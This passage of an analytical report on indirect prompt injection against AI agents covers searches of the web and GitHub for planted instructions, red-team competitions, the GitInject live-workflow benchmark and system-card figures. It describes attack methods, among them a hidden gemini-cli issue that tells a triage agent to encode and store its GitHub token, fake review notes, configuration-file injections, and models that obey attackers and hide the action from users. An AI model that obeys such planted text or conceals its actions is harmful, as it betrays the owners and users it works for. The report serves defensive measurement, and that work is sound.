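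Some paths don't appear in a workflow file. In Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer, the action's own code inserted the title into the prompt, and Wang and colleagues exclude flaws inside actions from their study. An agent can also fetch the text itself. The researchers recommend that maintainers put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent retrieve the rest with a restricted command. This keeps outsiders' text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it, and Daelman warns that attacks work by this route too. A project that followed the advice could drop out of TaintAWI's count even though an outsider could still plant instructions for its agent.

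## Searches for planted instructions on the web and on GitHub

The third factor in the exposure chain is the share of strangers' text that contains planted instructions, which the support-desk example assumed was 1 in 10,000. Workflow files can show where strangers' text reaches an agent, but they can't be used to measure this share. In 2026 three teams searched public text for real planted instructions.

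*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions. Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. All three searches found planted instructions, but few were attempts to steal data or misuse an agent's permissions.

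### Why keyword searches mislead

The obvious way to find planted instructions is to search for stock phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues collected such phrases from research papers and attack reports and varied the wording, for a total of 3,963 phrases. These matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl. Tutorials on prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks, so the team grouped the matches by context and checked them, partly by hand. They found that 12,075 (43%) were real planted instructions. The matches came from 999 hosts (roughly, websites), 285 of which had real planted instructions.

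Google had the same problem. Most of its first matches came from harmless material such as research papers and security blogs, so it used its Gemini model to classify the matches and then had people review the results.

Keyword searches do even worse on GitHub, where programmers often discuss security. Nakibly and Babo tried 3,721 phrases on one month of GitHub text. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything repository owners had written, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false, or about 17 false matches for each real one. Of the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were vulnerability reports and security discussions, and 12 were tests of injection detectors and similar software.

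Searching for a list of phrases also misses attacks that use other words. The EchoLeak email addressed the employee and never mentioned AI, so a search for text addressed to AI systems would probably have missed it.

Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for hidden text instead. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that loads the raw text of an issue receives them. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, not counting markers from known bots. One OpenAI model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger one kept 13,141.

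More than half of those, 7,890, contained only text from the project's own templates. When someone opens an issue, GitHub copies the template into it, including any hidden guidance, so the contributor seems to have written that guidance. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 items individually and accepted 2,281.

This review made the biggest difference for attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found another 11 attacks among items the model had put in a milder category, for a total of 43. Without the review, the published number of attacks would have been about 24 times as high.

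### What the rates are rates of

| Search | What it counted | Out of | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages with a planted instruction | 1.2 billion web addresses | 8 |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 12,075 planted instructions | 1.2 billion web addresses | 10 |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 285 hosts | 24.8 million hosts | 11 |
| Nakibly and Babo | 2,281 items with a hidden planted instruction | 142.7 million GitHub items | 16 |
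| Nakibly and Babo | 43 attacks | 142.7 million GitHub items | 0.3 |

Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million with about 13 per million on the web, which they calculate by dividing all 15,387 instances in the web study by 1.2 billion. But 3,312 of those instances came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and the web study's team retrieved only results that matched one of its phrases. Nobody knows how many pages without a match those two services hold, so their instances can't be used to calculate a rate. For Common Crawl alone, the rate is 10 per million.

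The extra sources have a larger effect on the number of hosts, raising it from 285 to 2,042. A single wording, an instruction for the AI to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts.

These rates don't measure how likely an agent is to come across a planted instruction. The crawls count a rarely visited page the same as a popular one, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites. One operator can also fill many pages. For example, one wording that asks for a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Of the Common Crawl instances, 5,408 (45%) were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. An agent that receives only the page's text doesn't receive those instructions.

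A research agent that runs 10,000 times a month and opens 50 randomly chosen pages each time would open 500,000 pages a month. At a rate of 8 pages per million, about 4 of those would contain a planted instruction. Most of these instructions would be harmless to the company. In the full web dataset, 13 instances were attempts to extract secrets and 157 contained commands, such as one to delete files, together about 1.1% of the total. The agent would encounter one of these more dangerous instructions about once every two years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, so the actual rate could be quite different.

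### Who plants instructions, and why

On the web, the site's owner usually plants the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues attribute 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances to site operators, 17.6% to people who publish on someone else's platform, for example in a job advertisement, and 1.8% to comments and other user contributions. All of these people are outsiders to whoever runs the agent.

More than half of the full dataset, 8,469 instances, is meant to make an AI produce garbage. The most common wording is a request for random numbers. Protecting personal information or copyrighted work is the aim of 4,093 instances, and 3,096 are meant to make a bot reveal itself, for instance by including a certain phrase in a job application. One instance can belong to several categories. The researchers class the requests for garbage as offensive, which is a bit harsh, because some of them come with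 a ban on AI training, and a blogger who wants to spoil a scraper's data isn't trying to break into anyone's database.

Google found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and advice on how to summarize a page. One site tried to lure AI readers to another page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. It saw little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

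The mix is different on GitHub, where two thirds of the findings (1,519) are instructions that projects wrote for their own agents. In one project, several agents share a list of issues. Before starting work, each agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the first claim gets the job. Another 374 findings steer what an AI writes, often by asking for code reviews in a particular language. A further 345 restrict agents or ask them to identify themselves. One of these notes tells agents to leave part of a form to a human.

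The remaining 43 are attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party. The same instruction, such as one to skip a check, can therefore be a setting if a maintainer wrote it for the project's own agent, or an attack if a stranger wrote it.

Projects that put instructions in hidden comments also give attackers an opening, because anyone who can comment can imitate the format. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge, or a bypassed check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, but did not test whether the software that reads the markers checks who wrote them.

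### The attacks on GitHub

Of the 43 attacks, 19 try to steal secrets from the agent's environment, 16 try to use the agent for another task, and 8 try to forge its verdict. One of these 8 was an issue in a Microsoft repository with a fake internal note claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that the agent had to let it through.

The most elaborate theft attempt is in an issue opened on Google's gemini-cli repository in July 2026. It looks to a maintainer like an ordinary bug report about API keys with special characters. Hidden text, addressed to the agent that checks new issues for duplicates, claims that the agent is in a special maintenance mode. It then instructs the agent to use its shell tool to copy the job's GitHub token into the workflow's shared settings.

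Two details suggest the attacker knew the system well. The instruction has the agent encode the token, so GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs would not recognize it. It also has the agent store the token under a name that looks like normal agent output. If a later step printed or posted that value, the attacker could decode it and use the token with whatever permissions the job had.

Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the agent obeyed, so this is only known to be an attempt, though it is unlikely to be a random one. Nine of the 43 attacks name the target agent's tools or output fields, which an attacker would learn from the project's workflow files. Nineteen are in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 target an agent that the project itself runs.

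Because of this concentration, the average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide for a prominent project. Gemini-cli had four attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last attacks are 7,328 numbers apart, or about one attack per 2,400 items. That is over a thousand times the average rate. Gemini-cli is one of the most heavily attacked projects in the data, so its rate isn't typical either. But a company whose agent is well known and answers strangers should probably expect a rate closer to gemini-cli's than to the average.

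Other entries on the list are much less threatening. One account filed 11 of the 43 attacks on a single day, all in its own repositories. They tell any agent trying to fix the issue to first follow the account and star its other projects. This fits the definition of an attack, since the agent would be working for somebody else, but the worst result is that the account gains stars and a follower it didn't earn.

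Security researchers may have written some of the other attacks. Six attacks send data to services that testers often use to prove an attack worked. The attack authors' accounts were also fairly old, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still exist. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 clearly declared, harmless tests but kept those that could have received real secrets. This seems right, because the project would lose its token whether or not the attack was a test.

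On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text. Of the eight that had disappeared, seven were the popularity-seeking account's own issues, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that looks through old issues can still read it.

### Whether models obey the instructions found

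Both research teams tested current models on the planted instructions they had found. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed planted instructions in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, and in 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, 8%. According to the researchers, plain text raises the rate because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

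Failed trials account for little of the difference, so the researchers' explanation still holds. The longer formats exceeded what some models can take in, and about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the complete-response trials ended in an error. Excluding those trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%.

The models in this test had no tools to misuse, so a model that obeyed a planted instruction just wrote a bad summary, for instance by switching to German. Many of the planted instructions were jokes or clumsy attempts to deter scrapers, and nobody had designed them to beat a particular model.

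The GitHub replay is closer to an agent at work. Nakibly and Babo gave five models each of the 43 attacks, along with a short job description, such as labelling issues or reviewing code. The models could request four tools, including a shell, but these were fake and only recorded the requests. They counted a model as obeying an attack if it requested the attacker's action when the issue included the hidden text but not when that text was removed.

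Four of the five models never obeyed the planted instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, obeyed in 8 of 43 cases (19%). Seven of those eight were among the 17 attacks in which it played an agent that sorts new issues, a failure rate of 41% in that role. That rate is worrying because an agent that runs on every new issue is a natural place to save money by using a small model.

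The zeros are also uncertain, because each model had only one try per attack, and zero out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Two of the Claude models often gave no answer, Sonnet in 16 cases and Opus in 22, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue unsorted. None of the five models followed the instruction in the gemini-cli issue, but the test included no Gemini model, which is presumably what that project's agent runs on.

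No model obeyed the instructions once the researchers removed the HTML comments. This result was inevitable because they had searched issues and pull requests only for instructions inside such comments. It is weak evidence for stripping hidden text as a general defense, because an attacker can put the instruction in visible text.

### Whether planted instructions are becoming more common

Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no counts. An increase from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance. An increase from 25,000 to 33,000 would be too large for chance, but a single operator could have caused it by copying the same text onto thousands of pages. The monthly editions of Common Crawl also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is some evidence of growth, but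 too weak to support a forecast.

The web study can't show whether planted instructions are becoming more common, because its main data come from one edition, October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had a planted instruction then. But the researchers started from pages that had an instruction in October 2025, so they missed pages whose owners had removed one by then, and the 66% figure doesn't show that the number grew by half in a year.

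The best data on growth comes from GitHub, where Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026. The last column leaves out the 11 issues from the popularity-seeking account.

| Month (2026) | New items, millions | All findings per million | Projects directing their own agents, per million | Attacks | Attacks without the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
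| June | 18.9 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 15 | 4 |
| July | 22.0 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 5 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 4 | 4 |

The overall rate more than doubled between June and September, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Nearly all of the increase came from projects directing their own agents. The combined rate for everything else was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, with a temporary peak in August when more projects added notes restricting or steering agents.

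The attacks show no clear trend. Without the 11 issues, there were four in June and four in September, while the number of new items rose by 55%, so the rate fell. With such small numbers, a real doubling or decline could go unnoticed, but a tenfold increase would have been hard to miss.

### Claims that attackers have weaponized injection

Security companies make stronger claims. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, wrote in *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, that injection through web pages "is no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks.

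Unit 42's best example is a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, using invisible text and several encodings and languages. It was clearly made for a criminal purpose, unlike most of what the web searches found. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking agent in real use.

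The two statements are compatible if "weaponized" means only that criminals have deployed the technique, but many readers will take it to mean that the technique works. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording in the post's conclusion, that attackers are "already experimenting".

Unit 42 also ranks its cases by what the author intended, regardless of whether it could work. It would rate a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database "critical", even if no agent with a database ever reads it. By this method, data destruction makes up 14.2% of the detections, after irrelevant output at 28.6%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

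Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more examples, which the security company Forcepoint found. His post came out in the same week as Google's, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One of the planted instructions is to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another is to make a donation. Others are to hand over an API key, delete files, or visit the site's administration page. Most of the rest are milder, such as a request to credit the site's author in any summary.

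Sewani also calls injection "actively weaponized", but he documents no agent that obeyed the instructions. Some of his examples look more like jokes or puzzles than crimes. The page that asks for an API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", which is what players search for in hacking contests. Another text is labeled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to make the text look like a developer's note, but the simpler explanation is that someone wrote it as a joke.

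He also argues that identical wording on several sites suggests organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 wordings covering 95% of their full dataset, but say their data don't show coordination. Site owners can copy a popular phrase from one another, as they do with other code.

The companies' examples can't simply be added up either, because the PayPal page is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. Unit 42's own post also contains what is, strictly speaking, a planted instruction: an opening notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

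### Where the searches could not look

The 43 attacks are a minimum. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so they would have missed instructions in visible titles, such as those in the Cline attack and Guan's attack on Anthropic's code reviewer. For comments, the census relied on a public archive that had become very incomplete and included only about 2% of GitHub's new issues in August 2026.

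The keyword lists for the web searches favor well-known English phrases, so Khodayari and colleagues expect to have missed instructions that were disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images. A site can also show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and send Common Crawl a page without it. Careful attackers have more reason to do this than pranksters, so the searches probably undercount serious attacks more than jokes.

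Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, which Google plans to study separately. It contains no support tickets, sales enquiries or mailboxes like those that received the phishing emails Barracuda analysed.

The rate may be far higher in private channels. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of real résumés that found hidden injections in about 1% of them, or 10,000 per million. An applicant knows that software may read the résumé, has a reason to influence it, and loses nothing by trying. Someone who wants a refund from a shop's support agent is in much the same position. The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 for the shop's tickets could therefore be 100 times too low, even though it is already about 300 times the rate of attacks on GitHub.

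## Controlled tests: how often agents obey injected instructions

Few of the instructions that researchers found in public text were serious attacks, so the low rates at which models followed them are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. In a controlled test, people write instructions designed to make an agent obey, and testers count how often it does. The result helps estimate the fourth factor of the exposure chain, which the support-desk example set at 2%.

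InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, are the best-known early benchmarks. Each gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment and checks whether it follows an instruction planted in the data its tools return. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites InjecAgent's finding that agents based on GPT-4 obeyed the planted instructions in 24% of attacks. It describes AgentDojo as a set of 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated applications. Nobody would now deploy the models of that time, and a fixed list of attacks quickly becomes outdated because developers train new models to resist known attacks.

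### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, collected new attacks through a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks.

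In the email scenario described earlier, where the agent hides a message about a contract deadline, contestants wrote only part of a marketing email. The earlier steps, in which the user asked for urgent messages and the agent fetched the inbox, were fixed. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools before writing its summary. A program checked whether it had marked the right email as read, and an AI judge scored the summary from 0 to 10 on how well it hid the manipulation, with a pass mark of 7.

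In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent obeyed the attacker and didn't mention it to the user. Dziemian and colleagues justify the second condition by arguing that users tend to see only the agent's final answer, because the logs of its actions are too long to check.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The models obeyed more often than these figures suggest, because an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53). Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about 24% of cases, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it obeyed in about 2% of attempts. The 2% is the relevant figure for the kettle shop, because nobody reads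 the agent's summary before the stolen record goes out.

An average also doesn't show how many scenarios a model is vulnerable in. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training because they came from real transcripts. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was weak and could easily be due to chance, while the differences between model families were large.

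Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from contestants and shuffled them for each person, which makes the result less suspicious.

### What the competition's rates can be used for

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not real-world frequencies. Contestants also had details that gave them an advantage over a stranger, such as the identifier of the email to mark as read. The organizers asked vendors to turn off any filters they ran around their models.

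The upper bound applies to an average attempt under these rules, and some real attackers could do better. The competition allowed no follow-up messages, whereas someone who writes to a support desk can read the reply and try again in the same thread. Its rates also include the failed attempts made while developing a working text. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker who already has a working text would therefore succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time.

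Contestants were still beating even the strongest models at about the same rate after thousands of attempts. For some of the weaker models, the rate jumped after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, probably because someone had found a method that others reused or adapted. One template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

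To test whether attackers can practice on one model and then attack another, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. So, at least with these attacks, practicing privately on a free model helps little against the strongest commercial ones. An attacker would have to practice on the commercial service itself, where the vendor might notice.

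### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

GitInject runs real GitHub workflows, whereas the competition simulated the agents' surroundings. For each test, it creates a new repository, installs an AI workflow, and submits a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then runs the job as usual, and GitInject checks the result, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment. When the attack aimed to produce a misleading code review, an AI judge decided whether it had succeeded, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

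Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows for Cline and for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In some, the planted instruction was in the text of a pull request or issue, as in the attacks on Cline and gemini-cli. In others, it was in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which maintainers use to tell an agent about their project. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. When the workflow downloads the proposed code, the agent loads the file as if the maintainers had written it.

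The table shows how many models each type of attack succeeded against. The eleven scenarios fit into seven rows because the configuration-file attacks count as a separate scenario for each vendor.

| Attack | Where the instruction was | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | Configuration file | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Hide a security flaw from the review | Configuration file | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
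| Steal a credential | Pull request text | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Hide a security flaw from the review | Pull request text | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – |
| Steal a credential | Issue text | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| List the owner's private repositories | Issue text | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | Pull request text | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

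The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and it worked either every time or never. They calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. They also had another model reword two of the attacks ten times each. All the reworded configuration files worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none of the reworded pull requests did, so the results didn't depend on one particular wording.

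Isbarov and colleagues report 15 confirmed attacks out of 23 combinations of attack and workflow. A combination counts as confirmed if the attack works on even the weakest model, so this figure is not an attack success rate. The count also includes the four attacks that run up the owner's bill by using very long pull requests to make the agent do expensive work. Each cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and $0.32 even when the model refused. These attacks are a nuisance, but they reveal little about whether a model would act against its owner's interests.

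Of the nine models in the main comparison, three fell for at least one attempt to steal data or mislead a review through pull request or issue text, while seven fell for instructions in at least one configuration file. In one test, the proposed code contained a subtle flaw in a security check, and an added configuration file told the reviewer that another team handled such code. Claude mentioned the flaw only when the file was absent.

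Training a model to distrust text from strangers doesn't help much if the surrounding software presents that text as the owner's. AgentForger exploited the same weakness in a different product. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did resist the instructions in the configuration files, so the choice of model can still matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, followed both kinds of injected instructions.

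Two choices made the attacks easier. The workflows ran without a maintainer's approval, which GitHub can require for outside contributors. For Gemini, the researchers also changed the workflow's trigger to one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. This trigger isn't the default in Google's example, but Google documents it as an option, with a security warning, so some projects probably use it.

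### What simulated tools miss

A live test measures the last two factors of the exposure chain together, because an attack succeeds only if the model obeys the injected instruction and the system allows the resulting action. In a simulation, the result depends on how well the fake tools imitate the real ones.

To compare simulated results with real ones, Isbarov and colleagues recreated 69 combinations of attack, model and task in three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a similar tool called ToolEmu. Fourteen of the attacks had worked on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of them and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. The other two simulators predicted failure every time, so they missed all fourteen. They still matched the real outcome more often than AgentDojo (80% against 74%) because most of the attacks failed.

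Many of the simulator's misses occurred because its fake shell returns nothing. When a GitHub workflow downloads a project's code, it may leave the job's access token in a settings file. An agent that obeys an instruction to read that file gets a working token. In the simulator it gets nothing, so the attack seems to have failed even though the agent obeyed. The false alarms occurred because the real machine hid some credentials from the agent and blocked connections to outside servers, while the simulator did neither.

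Even a live test can mislead if it runs from the wrong account. In one attack, text in an error log led an agent to replace a published version of the software with unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it as an outsider, the workflow never started, because it needed information that GitHub leaves out for outsiders' pull requests.

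The miss rates shouldn't be applied to simulators in general. Six of the ten tasks in the comparison relied on things that exist only on a real GitHub machine, so the simulators were bound to do badly, and the researchers acknowledge that none of the three was built for this setting. A simulated mailbox may be much closer to a real one. A test that counts the model's request as a success, as the replay of GitHub attacks did, avoids the problem of empty results but measures only whether the model obeys.

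### Results for newer models

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose and how many tries they allow. For example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but the rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues tried the 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

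The 87% calculated earlier for a determined attacker assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Under that assumption, a 4.7% chance per attempt would mean a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The last figures above are lower, especially at a hundred, so persistence helps an attacker, but less than the formula predicts. This suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly.

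Gray Swan's newer benchmark measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, which also cover competitors' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan evaluation that used 1,810 attacks from two competition rounds in 2026.

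| Model | Within 15 attempts, Opus 5 comparison | Within 15 attempts, Astra comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two columns, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Astra was also tested with its safeguards on. In their respective columns, Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's and Opus 5's is a tenth. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to fool than Astra, but a proper comparison would need the same attacks and settings for both.

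With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, down from 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The much older Opus 4.5 also had a 0.5% rate in the competition, but this doesn't mean that it and Opus 4.8 are equally easy to fool, because the newer benchmark consists of selected attacks. Gray Swan also gave each lab the competition attacks on that lab's own models. Training on such attacks would help a lab's models resist similar ones, but wouldn't necessarily make them safer against new kinds of attack.

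OpenAI's internal test shows a much larger improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The success rate per attack therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra's strong result against this attacker is expected. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% within 15 attempts is better evidence of how Astra would do against people.

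The internal test's ranking of the GPT-5.6 models conflicts with two other tests, which is another reason to distrust it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that individual indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the safest of the three. But the Gray Swan results quoted by Schneier on Security rank the other GPT-5.6 models below Sol, and in the replay of real GitHub attacks, Luna was the only one of five models to obey any of them.

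The success rate of injections against a model also varies with what the agent is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an automated Gray Swan attacker, which adapts its text as it goes, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The higher coding rate for Opus 4.8 probably reflects a harder test rather than a decline in the models' resistance to injections.

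The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own test. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The result is impressive, but calling the problem solved would require similar results over many more attempts, from testers with no stake in the product.

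### Why a lower rate can mean more successful attacks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand shops like the one in the kettle example each receive 10,000 tickets a month. A year later, the model obeys injected instructions a quarter as often. But three times as many shops now use agents, and attackers have noticed the increase and plant instructions four times as often.

| | First year | Second year |
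|---|---|---|
| Shops with an agent | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tickets per month | 10 million | 30 million |
| Share with a planted instruction | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Planted instructions per month | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance that the model obeys | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that permissions let the action through | 50% | 50% |
| Successful injections per month | 10 | 30 |

The success rate per attempt fell by three quarters, but the number of successful injections tripled because there were three times as many shops. The risk to each shop stayed at 0.01 successes a month, because attackers made four times as many attempts per shop, which cancelled out the improvement in the model. An insurer that covers every shop would see claims triple.

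As long as permissions stay the same, successful injections increase whenever the number of planted instructions that agents read grows by a larger factor than the attack success rate falls. Measured reductions in that rate range from a factor of 2.5 per attempt (Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, on Gray Swan's benchmark) to 18 (GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, on OpenAI's own). Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on AI coding products rose nearly eightfold in a year. If the number of planted instructions that agents read had grown as fast, successful injections would have increased with the smaller reduction and decreased with the larger one.

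GitHub workflow files are another measure of exposure. Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's claude-code-action, while Wang and colleagues had found 5,212 in the spring. The figures for OpenAI's and Google's actions are also four to seven times higher in the later count, and a similar jump for all three could come largely from a different way of counting.

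Companies also don't all switch to the safest model when it comes out. If 90% of planted instructions reach a model that obeys 0.2% of them, and the other 10% reach a cheap or outdated model that obeys 5%, the average rate is 0.68%, and the weaker model accounts for nearly three quarters of the successful attacks.

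## What reduces the exposure, and how well it has been tested

Switching to a model that is harder to fool changes one factor in an agent's exposure. The company running the agent also decides when it runs, whose text it reads and what it can do afterwards, and there are defenses for each of these. Most published measurements of the defenses come from benchmarks, not from agents in regular use.

### When the agent runs and whose text it reads

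Not running an agent is the surest way to avoid an injection, and six government agencies recommend this for some jobs. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the kettle shop's agent, which opens customer records. The guidance also suggests asking whether a repetitive process could be dropped. The agencies base this advice on their judgment and offer no measurements.

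A milder measure is to limit who can trigger the agent. On GitHub, this seems to work well where it exists, though few of the available actions offer it. A stranger's bug report then has to wait for a maintainer, and if the maintainer starts the agent by hand, the agent still reads the stranger's text.

A company can also restrict what an agent reads according to who wrote it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that an internal coding agent should read only material that traces back to trusted authors, and that an email assistant could read only messages from people such as close friends. The restriction fails when an attacker takes over a friend's account, or when the friend forwards a stranger's message. A support desk can't use this method because it has to read messages from strangers.

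### Cleaning and filtering the text

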